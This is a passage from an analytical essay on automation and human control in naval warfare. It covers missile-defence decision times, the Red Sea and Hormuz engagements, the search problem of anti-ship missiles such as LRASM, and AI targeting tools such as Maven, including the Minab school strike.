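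These weapons have made automatic defence normal naval practice, and American policy exempts many supervised defensive systems from the special review it requires for other autonomous weapons. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air defence systems, argues that decades of such automation have gradually reduced meaningful human control over particular attacks. The timing of a Phalanx engagement is consistent with that argument, but a slower weapon with more human involvement would not necessarily have protected the crew.

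### Why many missiles are harder than one

Saturation means sending more missiles at once than the defenders can handle. In Cowden's even exchange, eight missiles arrive for every ship. Suppose a crew assesses them one at a time and needs ten seconds for each. If the missiles fly at 1,000 metres per second, the crew can assess only two before the other six arrive. At 300 metres per second, it can assess all eight in 80 seconds, but the last missile is then only 1.7 kilometres away.

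When many missiles arrive at once, the captain could judge that the ship is under attack and approve interceptors against the whole group in a single ten-second decision, leaving software to assign a weapon to each missile. Large salvos are therefore a strong argument for automating the assignment and timing of shots, but a weaker one for removing human approval altogether. Approving a whole group is risky because the captain relies on the software to have included only missiles. If it has included a friendly helicopter, the crew might not check that target separately.

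Automation also cannot remove physical limits. Many naval interceptors need a radar beam from the ship to light up the target in the last part of their flight. According to The War Zone, an Arleigh Burke-class destroyer has three of these illuminating radars and a Ticonderoga-class cruiser has four. If each can serve one target at a time, a destroyer facing eight missiles must engage them in at least three groups. Aegis software schedules the interceptions so that the radars are free when needed, which would be very hard to do by hand in 26 seconds. Newer interceptors with their own radar seekers ease this limit but still take up space in the launchers.

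In Hughes's historical figures, which Hilger cites, warships that put up no defence had a 68 percent chance of being hit, compared with 26 percent for those that put up a credible one. Even a credible defence may do little against a large salvo. If each of eight missiles independently had a 26 percent chance of hitting, the ship would take about two hits on average and would escape unharmed only 9 percent of the time. Wills's objection to old data applies to these figures too.

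### Getting time back from aircraft

A ship can detect missiles beyond its own horizon by using a sensor higher up. For an aircraft at 6,000 metres, the same formula gives a horizon of about 330 kilometres against a missile at 5 metres. The aircraft's radar may not detect something so small at that distance, but if it detected the faster missile at even 200 kilometres, the crew could spend a full minute deciding what to do and still intercept it about 66 kilometres away.

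To use this warning, the ship also needs a network that shares tracking data accurate enough to fire on, and an interceptor with its own radar seeker. The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability is one such network. European Security & Defence explains that it can hand a target to the ship or aircraft best placed to intercept it, even if that unit cannot see the target on its own radar. The interceptor, such as the SM-6, needs its own seeker because the ship's illuminating radars cannot reach a target below the horizon.

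According to Warrior Maven, the commander of an American carrier group in the Red Sea in 2024 said that carrier jets had been valuable as airborne sensors, helping warships see and track incoming missiles and drones.

A peer navy would try to shoot down early-warning aircraft, drive them off or jam their links. Without their warning, a fleet can detect missiles only within its ships' own horizons and has to rely more on automatic modes. Early-warning aircraft, and fighters to protect them, are an alternative to some of the automation because they give people time to decide.

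### What happened in the Red Sea

The best evidence on human decision times comes from American destroyers defending themselves and merchant ships against the Houthis. Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer *Mason*, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in February 2024 that his ship could detect a ballistic missile one to two minutes before it arrived, and that he then had 9 to 15 seconds to decide what to do (Rev, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*). By the time of the interview, *Mason* and three other American warships in the area had shot down more than a dozen ballistic missiles.

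In Smith's account, a person does have time to approve a shot, but the threat is an unusual one. A ballistic missile travels at about five times the speed of sound, but it can give more warning than a slower missile that skims the sea, because it comes down from high altitude, where the curve of the Earth does not hide it. The rest of the one to two minutes presumably goes on tracking the missile, working out where it will land and flying the interceptor out to meet it.

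Crews also sometimes had earlier clues. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez told CBS that a missile attack would follow five or ten minutes after a Houthi surveillance drone appeared. A captain who recognised this pattern could prepare the ship well before there was a missile to detect. The attackers also aimed most of their missiles and drones at merchant ships, and they did not fire dozens of fast missiles at a single destroyer, which a peer fleet might do.

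The closest call that officials have confirmed came on January 30, 2024. CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East, announced that the destroyer *Gravely* had shot down an anti-ship cruise missile. A senior defence official confirmed to Navy Times (2024) that the missile had come within a nautical mile of the ship and that Phalanx had destroyed it. Tollast (2024) says such missiles travel at around 1,100 kilometres an hour, or just over 300 metres per second. At that speed, *Gravely* was five or six seconds from being hit.

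The *Gravely* incident shows why ships carry a close-in weapon, but not that the outer defences failed because people were too slow. Destroyers had previously intercepted these missiles at eight miles or more, according to The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. The official would not explain why this one got so much closer and denied that Houthi attacks had become more sophisticated. Late detection, an interceptor that missed or a slow decision could each be the reason. Officials did not disclose whether Phalanx fired automatically or an operator approved the shot, though the few seconds available make automatic fire plausible.

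An engagement off Israel in June 2025 shows how people and software can divide the work. According to Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel* (2026), several unidentified drones were circling the destroyer *Thomas Hudner* at about 2,300 metres when one descended and accelerated towards it. The crew manoeuvred the ship to see what the drone would do, judged it hostile and fired a missile that hit it less than a mile away. This revealed a second drone close behind, too near for the ship's missiles. The combat system chose the main gun, which hit the drone with its third shot a few hundred feet from the ship.

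People judged whether the drone was hostile, and they could take their time because it was slow. Software then chose a weapon that could still work. It is unclear from the report, which relies on an anonymous Navy official, whether a person then approved the gunfire. Waiting to be sure also carried a risk, since the second drone had come very close by the time the ship dealt with the first.

### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

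The fighting with Iran in 2026 put American destroyers under heavier and more varied attack. Defence officials told CBS that on May 4 *Truxtun* and *Mason* passed through the Strait of Hormuz into the Persian Gulf under sustained fire from missiles, drones and fast boats. The Washington Examiner's *Two US destroyers transit Strait of Hormuz under Iranian missile barrage* (2026) adds that Apache helicopters and other aircraft helped repel the attacks and that neither ship was damaged.

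Three days later, Iran attacked *Truxtun*, *Mason* and *Rafael Peralta* as they sailed back out. CENTCOM (2026) reported "multiple missiles, drones and small boats" and no hits on American forces, but The Deep Dive reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed to have caused "significant damage".

A ship in a narrow strait may have even less warning, because the coast can be closer than the radar horizon and a missile launched from there may have less than 26 kilometres to travel. Army Recognition points out that Iran can also fire from several directions and hide small boats among civilian traffic. The destroyers came through the attack, which is good evidence that layered defences can handle a mixed attack. However, CENTCOM did not release the number of missiles, so we can't tell how close the attack came to saturating those defences.

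CENTCOM did not disclose which weapons stopped the missiles or whether any ship was in an automatic mode, so the transits do not show whether human approval would have been too slow. The destroyers also had air cover that a peer navy would contest.

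## Why are anti-ship missiles given the power to choose a target?

When a ship fires an anti-ship missile from long range, the target will have moved by the time the missile arrives, so the missile has to find it again. The more sea the missile searches, the more likely it is to come across a vessel that nobody meant to attack.

### The area of uncertainty

Suppose a patrol aircraft reports an enemy destroyer 240 nautical miles away (a nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres), and a ship immediately fires a missile that flies at 480 knots, or 480 nautical miles an hour. The flight takes 30 minutes. At 30 knots, the destroyer can travel 15 miles in that time, so it may be anywhere within 15 miles of its reported position when the missile arrives. This circle is the area of uncertainty, and its size is:

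area = π × (ship's speed × time since the last sighting)²

Here it comes to about 700 square nautical miles, slightly less than Luxembourg. Because the time is squared, short delays have a large effect.

| Missile speed | Age of the sighting at launch | Time the target has to move | Area of uncertainty (square nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 knots | 0 minutes | 30 minutes | about 700 |
| 480 knots | 10 minutes | 40 minutes | about 1,250 |
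| 2,400 knots | 0 minutes | 6 minutes | under 30 |
| 2,400 knots | 10 minutes | 16 minutes | about 200 |

If the sighting is fresh, a missile five times faster nearly removes the problem of the target moving during the flight. If the sighting is ten minutes old, the area where the target could be when the fast missile arrives is seven times as large as with a fresh sighting.

The full circle is a worst case. A fleet that knows the target's course, or knows that the destroyer has to stay near a carrier it is protecting, can aim at the likeliest part of the circle. But a missile's seeker still covers only part of the area at once. If it scans a strip ten miles wide, and the destroyer is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle, a missile that flies straight across the middle has about a 42 percent chance of detecting the destroyer. The chance falls to 31 percent if the sighting was already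 ten minutes old at launch. A slow missile therefore has to search, and its software has to determine whether a ship it finds is the right one.

### The Tomahawk that searched for ships

During the Cold War, the US Navy built a missile to do this. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM) had a speed of about 475 knots and a range of 250 nautical miles, closely matching the slow missile in the example. Surface ships began carrying it in 1982.

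A crew fired TASM along the target's bearing, using an estimated range. If the missile had found nothing by the end of that flight, Work explains, it began a radar search designed to cover everywhere the target could have gone at full speed since launch. The reference article *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk* describes a winding flight path, during which one sensor searched for enemy radar signals while the missile's own radar tried to lock on to a ship. After locking on, the missile dropped close to the water. It could briefly climb to check the target's position, or turn to strike from an unexpected side.

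According to a U.S. Naval Institute history of the Tomahawk, the fleet could not identify and target ships several hundred miles away when TASM was in service, and a fast ship could move a long way during the missile's subsonic flight. The Navy retired TASM in the early 1990s, by which time the Soviet collapse had also removed its main intended target.

The land-attack Tomahawk, which shared most of its airframe with the anti-ship version, became one of the best-known weapons of the 1991 Gulf War. Its targets were buildings, which don't move. The anti-ship version failed mainly for lack of scouting and recognition, and a better engine or warhead would have helped little.

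Work counts TASM as an autonomous weapon, even though the crew that fired it had a particular ship in mind. That seems right, because a missile that searches hundreds of square miles with little ability to tell a cruiser from a tanker may well attack something else.

### A weapon the Pentagon refused to field

The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) was a weapon for hunting mobile missile launchers. It passed its tests but never entered service. According to Work, it could fly up to 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its library of approved targets. It could search more ground when the area was closer because it had more fuel left. Pentagon leaders worried that it would attack unintended targets, especially in larger or longer searches.

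The LOCAAS search area was less than a tenth of the 700 square miles in the naval example. Open sea usually contains far fewer objects than the same area of land, so the two risks are not directly comparable. But LOCAAS is good evidence that the military does not always adopt a useful weapon. The Pentagon turned it down even though it worked and commanders had a clear need for it after Iraq's mobile launchers proved hard to find in 1991.

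A data link would have let a person check each target, but Work says it would also have raised the cost and given the enemy a new weakness to exploit. The link is still a weakness under current Department of Defense policy. If a weapon cannot finish its attack within the intended time and area, it must either end the attack or get more input from its operator, and if the enemy has jammed the link, it can only end the attack. This is expensive, because the newest American anti-ship missiles cost more than three million dollars each.

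### What LRASM does

Lockheed Martin's Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), which entered service in 2018, is the main American successor to TASM. NAVAIR, the Navy's aviation command, says in its fact sheet *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)* that the missile is meant to reduce dependence on scouting aircraft, network links and GPS. It can work from "less-precise target cueing data", so it can cope with a larger area of uncertainty about the target's position.

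LRASM flies towards the target area using GPS and its own motion sensors. Its receiver picks up radar transmissions, so it can change course to avoid an unexpected air defence radar. In the target area, its software compares what the sensors detect with a stored library of threats, according to Hindustan Times' *US B-2 bombers equipped with LRASM* (2026). Near the end, the missile drops to just above the waves and uses an infrared camera to confirm the target and choose where to hit it.

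Comparing radar transmissions is an advance on TASM. A warship's air defence radar uses frequencies and pulse patterns that no merchant ship uses, so a receiver can rule out most civilian traffic without an image. If the warship keeps its radar off, the missile depends more on the camera.

Missiles in a salvo can also share the search. Three missiles flying side by side, each scanning a ten-mile strip, could cover the circle's 30-mile width in one pass. The one that detects the target can send the target's position to the others over a short radio link, which is harder to jam than a link to a ship hundreds of miles away. Work expected such weapons to coordinate their attacks after launch and to make up for any missiles the defences shoot down. This would help concentrate fire, since the salvo equations show how easily an attacker can waste missiles by spreading them badly.

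### What tests have shown

Official tests support the claim that LRASM can find and hit a moving ship. In 2013, a B-1 bomber released a prototype off California. *Anti-ship missile prototype successfully conducts first solo test flight* (2013), a release from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, reports that the missile followed a planned route for about half the distance, then switched to autonomous guidance, detected the moving target and hit it. The target was an uncrewed 260-foot vessel. Two other vessels were in the area, and the missile did not target either of them. DARPA had designed the flight mainly to check how the missile flew and how its sensors performed, so the hit went beyond the test's main goals.

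Later results were more mixed. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, reported several more hits on a moving ship in tests up to the 2018 fiscal year, but called that year's limited testing only partially successful. It also warned that the Navy might not be able to validate its computer models for assessing the missile. The Navy needs these models because it cannot afford to fire enough missiles to test every combination of weather, traffic and countermeasures.

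Navy Times' *The Pentagon’s weapons tester has an update* (2021) reported that DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, had found "multiple hardware and software failures" in the missile's first version and wanted harder, more realistic tests of the upgrade. DOT&E's *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1* reported that the Navy was still testing that upgrade three years later.

In June 2026, a B-2 bomber fired an LRASM at a decommissioned amphibious ship, the former USS *Juneau*, during an exercise in the western Pacific. None of these public accounts mentions a target that used jamming or decoys, though DOT&E's fuller assessments are classified. The public accounts are therefore good evidence that the missile can find a ship, but weak evidence that it can do so when the crew is trying to deceive it.

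The evidence that missiles can cooperate is weaker. New Atlas reports that the Navy and Lockheed Martin had four LRASMs in the air at once with minimal human guidance, but this does not show that the missiles can divide up an enemy formation. The article's example of what they could do is an imagined battle set in the next decade.

Some of the publicity goes well beyond the evidence. The headline of Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy asks Lockheed Martin for artificial intelligence (AI) to double the range* (2025) credits AI with extending the reach of the C-3, a new version of the LRASM, to about 1,000 miles. Software can save some fuel by choosing a better route, but a missile that flies twice as far needs more fuel, a more efficient engine or less drag. TWZ's *Land Attack Capability Axed On AGM-158C LRASM Anti-Ship Missile* reports that the Navy had dropped the C-3's planned ability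 to attack targets on land and postponed its entry into service to autumn 2026.

Public information on rival missiles is even poorer. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, cites a Chinese newspaper report about a family of cruise missiles with "high levels of artificial intelligence" and notes that the newspaper did not explain what this meant. Such reports are weak evidence that a rival already has missiles that choose their own targets.

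The US military is fitting LRASM to more aircraft. Newdick (2026) reports in *B-52 To Get Stealthy AGM-158C Long-Range Anti-Ship Missiles* that all three types of American bomber will be able to carry the missile once the B-52 is added.

### Is LRASM semi-autonomous?

NAVAIR describes LRASM as semi-autonomous, as does DARPA in *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile*. The Department of Defense exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review that most autonomous weapons must pass before development and again before fielding.

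Under the directive's test, LRASM is semi-autonomous when an officer sends it after a particular destroyer, and autonomous when an officer sends it after any destroyer of that class. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues more generally that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

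The Observer Research Foundation argues that LRASM is not fully autonomous because it does not select its target in flight and its operators feed it a continuous stream of data. The first reason agrees with the official description, but the second is less convincing because the Navy wanted a missile that would still work when the data stopped.

If the data stops, the semi-autonomous label becomes harder to defend. A library can identify a ship's class, but it may not identify the individual ship. Suppose two sister ships are 25 miles apart when the missile is launched. After 30 minutes, each could be up to 15 miles from where it started, so their areas of uncertainty overlap and the missile could find either one. A missile five times faster would avoid this, because each ship could move only three miles before it arrived.

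Hitting the wrong enemy destroyer may not trouble the officer who fired, but hitting a neutral country's ship is a much more serious mistake. Pakistan's navy, for example, operates Chinese-built frigates very similar to China's own.

A group can also break up before the missile arrives. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance detected it. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and it is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one. Ships have just as much reason to scatter, and a flotilla that detects a launch could spread over hundreds of square miles in half an hour.

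In June 2026, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a report NDTV carried, that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". For LRASM, this claim is defensible if "select" refers to the officer's choice before launch. In the ordinary sense of the word, though, a missile that detects three ships and attacks one of them has selected a target. The public evidence suggests that LRASM is semi-autonomous as the Navy says it uses it, but that its technology would also allow autonomous use. Under the directive, commanders would need specific approval to use it that way.

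### Ways to keep the choice with people

A navy can shrink the area of uncertainty instead of giving the missile more freedom to search it. One way is to send the missile the target's new position during the flight. If the slow missile in the example receives the destroyer's new position halfway there, the area at arrival falls from about 700 square miles to about 180.

In a US Navy demonstration in January 2015, the destroyer *Kidd* launched a Tomahawk that changed course under guidance from an aircraft and hit a moving ship. AFCEA's *Tomahawk Cruise Missile Becomes Lead Anti-Ship Strike* (2015) quotes Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, calling it "an inexpensive game-changer". Operators can redirect current Tomahawks by satellite to one of 15 stored targets or to new coordinates. A newer version, the Maritime Strike Tomahawk, adds a seeker for moving ships, but the Navy has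 not published how it recognises them.

A missile depends more on its link the longer it flies. A current land-attack Tomahawk can fly about 900 nautical miles, which takes nearly two hours. In that time, a 30-knot ship could move anywhere within an area of almost 10,000 square miles. If jamming cuts the link early, the missile is unlikely to find its target without a long search of its own, so the designers have to decide what it does next. They could let it attack only if it finds a match within a few miles of the last reported position. This would keep the attack close to what a person approved, but more missiles would miss.

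A faster missile needs no updates if the first report is fresh, so jamming during its short flight makes little difference. But jamming that delays the first report by ten minutes still raises the area where the target could be to 200 square miles. A faster missile also gives the defenders more warning, because at 2,400 knots it has to stay high for most of the way to avoid the dense air near the surface. By the radar horizon formula, a ship could in principle detect a missile at 20,000 metres from almost 600 kilometres away, which is farther than the missile's whole flight. The crew might get up to six minutes' warning, compared with less than two for a sea-skimming missile at 480 knots.

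The third option is to get closer. If the ship or aircraft fires from 60 miles instead of 240, even the slow missile arrives in seven and a half minutes, and the area the target could have reached is about 44 square miles. But getting closer exposes the launcher to the enemy's weapons. A fleet can send a scout to watch the target instead, but the scout has to transmit its reports, which may reveal its position, and the enemy may be able to jam them. A crewed aircraft that carries its own missiles avoids this problem because its crew can fire at what they see.

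The U.S. Navy's budget documents place LRASM within a networked approach that the service says lets forces attack targets beyond the launcher's own radar horizon, while NAVAIR promotes the missile as less dependent on networks. This is sensible planning for links that work only some of the time, but it means the missile will have the most freedom to choose when people know least about what is around the target.

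### Torpedo mines

CAPTOR, the Cold War mine that released a torpedo at passing submarines, avoided the search problem by lying in wait. Its operators anchored it where they expected Soviet submarines to pass, so they did not need to know where the submarines were.

Work considers the risk of an unintended engagement with CAPTOR extremely low. The mine's sonar logic ignored surface ships and responded only to a particular type of submarine sound. There was no civilian traffic at those depths, and friendly submarines would have known where the minefields were. The argument is strong for that mine in those waters, and it shows that an autonomous weapon with simple recognition can be fairly safe if there is almost nothing else nearby to hit.

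The argument applies less well to some likely battlefields today. China and Vietnam both operate Russian-designed Kilo-class submarines in the South China Sea, so a mine set to recognize that class by sound could attack a submarine from a country outside the war. Research vehicles and underwater drones have also made the deep sea less empty. A mine can also attack weeks or months after its target was chosen, and unless it has a timer or can receive a signal to switch off, it will remain dangerous after a ceasefire.

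Navies are returning to mines that launch torpedoes. The US Navy has been developing Hammerhead, a moored canister that holds a modern lightweight torpedo, and wants large uncrewed submarines to be able to lay it. Russia offers a similar mine, the PMK-2, for export. The US directive on autonomous weapons excludes mines, so Hammerhead could detect, classify and attack a submarine without human input and still not need the review that a missile with the same autonomy would.

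### How automatic recognition fails

Automatic target recognition software measures what the sensors detect, such as a ship's length, its heat pattern or the pulses from its radar. It then calculates how closely these measurements match each entry in the library and accepts a match above a set threshold. Work points out that the weapon does not attack anything missing from the library, which protects many bystanders. But the software can still accept the wrong ship, and raising the threshold to make this less likely lets more enemy ships escape.

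The risk also depends on how many other ships are nearby. Suppose the software accepts the target 95 percent of the time and accepts each merchant ship it checks 5 percent of the time. The missile checks ships in random order and attacks the first match. If there is one merchant ship in the area, the chance of attacking it is about 3 percent. If there are seven, the chance of attacking one of them is about 17 percent, even though the software is equally accurate. These error rates are invented, but more merchant ships generally mean a higher chance of hitting one. This is a good reason to treat a smaller search area, which is likely to contain fewer of them, as a safety measure.

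The calculation also leaves out deception. An enemy can make a warship look like something else by switching off its military radars and using an ordinary navigation radar, cooling the hull with seawater, or changing the ship's outline. It can also make something else look like a warship, such as a small boat that carries radar reflectors and plays back a destroyer's transmissions. Either deception wastes the missile if it works, and a decoy may also draw the missile towards whatever is nearby.

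In the Falklands War, Argentina sank the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a large merchant ship converted to carry supplies, which had no decoys of its own. British warships had fired clouds of radar-reflecting chaff, and the most common explanation, which is probably right, is that two Exocets flew past the chaff, searched again and found the *Atlantic Conveyor*. A missile with a camera and a radio receiver is harder to fool, because a decoy has to match the target's heat, shape and transmissions as well as its radar echo. But if missiles share what they detect, one missile's mistake may mislead the others.

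People make identification errors too. Work cites an analysis of American operations in Afghanistan in which misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted, and human operators made most of those errors. He argues that better software would reduce such mistakes, and it may well do so for ships that behave normally. But Afghanistan is limited evidence for a fleet battle, because insurgents there could not build decoys to imitate the signatures in an American weapon's library.

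The Department of Defense requires testing against opponents who adapt, and its rules call for AI systems that developers can quickly reprogram with new data. Quick reprogramming may be essential because navies commonly keep some radar settings secret until war. A signal library built from peacetime recordings would not contain them. The attacking fleet would have to record the new signals, work out which ships were sending them and load the results into its remaining missiles before it fired again.

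## How does software speed up the choice of targets by command staffs?

Before a ship fires at a target hundreds of kilometres away, a command staff on land or aboard a flagship has to work out what the sensors have found and who should attack it. The target keeps moving while the staff works. In the earlier example, the destroyer moves at 30 knots and the missile flies for 30 minutes. If the staff needs half an hour to turn a sighting into an order, the destroyer could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square nautical miles when the missile arrives. A missile that searches a strip ten nautical miles wide across the middle of that area has about a 21 percent chance of finding it. If the staff needs only two minutes, the area shrinks to about 800 square nautical miles and the chance rises to 39 percent.

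A navy gets this benefit even if the enemy fires first. Faster software at headquarters can also reduce how much autonomy the missile needs, because it leaves the missile less sea to search.

### From a sighting to an order

The staff first has to merge its reports. Suppose a satellite photographs a ship at 10:00 and a drone's radar detects one five nautical miles from that position at 10:10. If both detected the same ship, it is travelling at 30 knots, which very few merchant ships can reach, so it is probably a warship. If they detected two different ships, the reports don't show how fast either one is moving. Software calculates which detections a single ship could have produced and joins them into a track. If it mistakenly joins detections of two ships, the error carries through to the later steps, because an officer who sees only the combined track has no reason to suspect a mistake.

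The staff then identifies the ship, ranks it against other targets, finds a unit that can reach it with a suitable weapon, and asks someone with the authority to approve the attack.

Much of the delay in choosing targets comes from moving information around. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, estimated that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which quotes him, describes analysts consulting several disconnected systems and printouts from terminals in different places. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) found similar delays later in the process, where Army staffs without the software sought permission and matched munitions to targets by hand.

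Software can shorten all of this without making the decision. It can also deliver a request for approval sooner, with the evidence attached. But the time the officer spends thinking gets shorter only if the officer thinks less about the decision or stops making it.

Software also needs data it can read. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied ammunition resupply and the 72-hour cycle for planning air missions. It concluded that the main obstacle was access to data, much of which is stored in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

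### What the American systems recommend

The main American targeting platform is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. According to CSIS, the version at Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image recognition software marks possible targets in satellite and drone imagery. When a user selects one, Maven ranks the aircraft or other units that could attack it by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Users can also ask questions about the data in plain English through a language model, which was Anthropic's Claude in the early part of the Iran war.

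Analysts are supposed to confirm the software's labels, and the chain of command approves the strike. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May that Maven had more than 50,000 users (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). He later said that commanders now receive satellite images in minutes with targets already marked, whereas they used to wait hours for the images alone (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026).

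On 25 June 2026, the Pentagon announced another set of tools, called Agent Network. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), describes AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". MeriTalk, a trade publication, adds that the agents recommend courses of action. Officially, the tools do not select or strike targets themselves, and commanders make every decision. Pacific Command, which would direct a war against China, is one of three commands helping to develop them. The department promised rigorous testing but published no results with the announcement.

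The Navy's own programme, Project Overmatch, began in 2020. Defense Daily describes the project's original aim as a shared picture of the battle that would help commanders match sensors with weapons. In *Anticipating the Future Fight*, an article for the Navy command that supports the project, Chen (2026) reports that more than 80 ships deploy with Overmatch capabilities. These include "AI-supported warfighting" and communications that can withstand interference. Chen gives no speed or error figures and does not explain what the software recommends or who approves its recommendations. Presumably the normal chain of command still approves attacks.

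The Navy sends Overmatch systems to ships faster than usual and accepts less thorough training as a result. Commander Rebecca Adams, who leads the rollout, told Chen that the lack of robust training was one of the risks. This risk is significant for targeting because sailors who barely know a tool are less likely to notice when it is wrong.

Naval staffs would do much of this work in the fleets' ten maritime operations centres. In early 2026 Mike Vernazza, the admiral responsible for equipping and training the centres, still spoke of AI there as something to introduce, saying of operational planning that "there's probably some AI to be done there", according to GovCIO Media's *Navy to Codify Data-Driven Warfare in Upcoming MOC Manual*.

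### Claims of "hours to seconds"

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools could turn processes that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds", as CSET quotes him. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", but said in the same statement that they had cut the time to synchronise targeting in Cooper's region from weeks to hours. Both figures may be true if they describe different steps, since searching through images might take seconds while agreeing on a full set of strikes takes hours.

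Similar claims come from industry. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) attributes an "hours to seconds" claim to Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp. In Military Times, an industry representative, Ben Outlaw, makes the same claim about uncrewed boats that scouted for the Army in a Philippine exercise. Neither account includes the timings needed to check the claim.

Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, made a narrower claim that is easier to believe. He credited AI with getting threat intelligence to cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. He was describing faster delivery of warnings, which requires no decision to attack.

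### Evidence from exercises

The best-known result comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Probasco reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. This is strong evidence that Maven saves labour, but it does not measure how much sooner a weapon reached any particular target, and the live rounds were fired at practice targets.

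In 2025, the US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH that compared software with human planners. In the second, people produced three attack plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. But Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that some of the AI plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as a poor choice of sensor for the weather. The Air Force still judged the software to be as accurate as people, and said one adjustment would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 percent.

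Checking can use up the time that the software saves. If an officer needs two minutes to check each of the ten plans, checking them all takes 20 minutes, longer than the human team spent writing its three plans. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At ten seconds per solution, one person would need almost 17 hours to look through 6,000.

The third experiment was more favourable to the software. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that AI tools produced plans in less than a minute, and that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable.

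The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems, including how to protect a disabled Navy ship. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that the company behind the best tool had reformatted all the briefing data beforehand. Generating plans was one of 13 steps towards an executable plan, and none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. The result suggests that software handles large amounts of new information well, but an experienced staff doing familiar work would probably score much better than 48 percent.

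### What happened in Iran

According to the Washington Institute, the American total was more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran and more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. CSIS says the first day's figure was ten times what was possible before Maven. The totals show that the staffs could sustain a very high output, but the totals also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were available and how many targets planners had listed before the war.

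*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives the most specific public account of the time saved. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to list proposed targets and assess how they fitted the aims of an operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes. This account comes from anonymous people involved in a Pentagon investigation rather than from a published measurement.

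On the first day, two American Tomahawks hit a school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the US military still classified the site as a Guard facility. Satellite images had shown the changes to the site for almost a decade. One analyst had noted them as early as 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

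The case is much better evidence that staff trusted the software too much than that the software was faulty. Officials told the newspaper that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. They also blamed the rushed schedule and deep cuts to the teams that work to prevent civilian harm. Palantir denied responsibility for the underlying data and said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon has not released its findings, and an old database can produce the same mistake without any AI.

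### How approval becomes nominal

Virginia Watson, in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, argues that algorithms increasingly determine which information commanders see and which targets come first, even where commanders keep their formal authority. Suppose software sorts 200 contacts at sea and shows an officer the ten it has labelled as enemy warships. The officer never considers a destroyer that the software has left among the other 190. If one of the ten is actually a tanker, the officer sees it labelled as a warship, along with the evidence that led the software to label it that way. To overrule the software, the officer needs different evidence, perhaps from a drone flight that takes ten minutes, while approving the attack takes one click.

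The more decisions each person has to make in an hour, the less time they have to check each one. According to Probasco, Army leaders hoped that Maven would help firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both the targets they chose and those they rejected. One person making all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each, while 20 people dividing the work would have 72 seconds. Both arrangements keep a human in the loop, but a person with 3.6 seconds can do little more than press a button.

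A higher pace can also multiply mistakes. Suppose, hypothetically, that five of every 100 recommended targets are wrong, and that reviewers catch four of those five when they have enough time but only one when they are hurried. A staff that carefully reviews 100 targets a day lets one error through, while a staff that rushes through 1,000 lets through 40. Even if the second staff were as careful as the first, it would let through 10 errors a day, so accuracy per target is an incomplete measure of safety.

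### Checks a tired staff would skip

The same software could also make approval more meaningful. A program can compare the age of every target record with the latest imagery, at any hour and for any number of targets. NDTV reported that some targeting experts have proposed automatically checking targets against public sites such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person for review. After Minab, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind each target for anything that would rule it out. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some anomalies.

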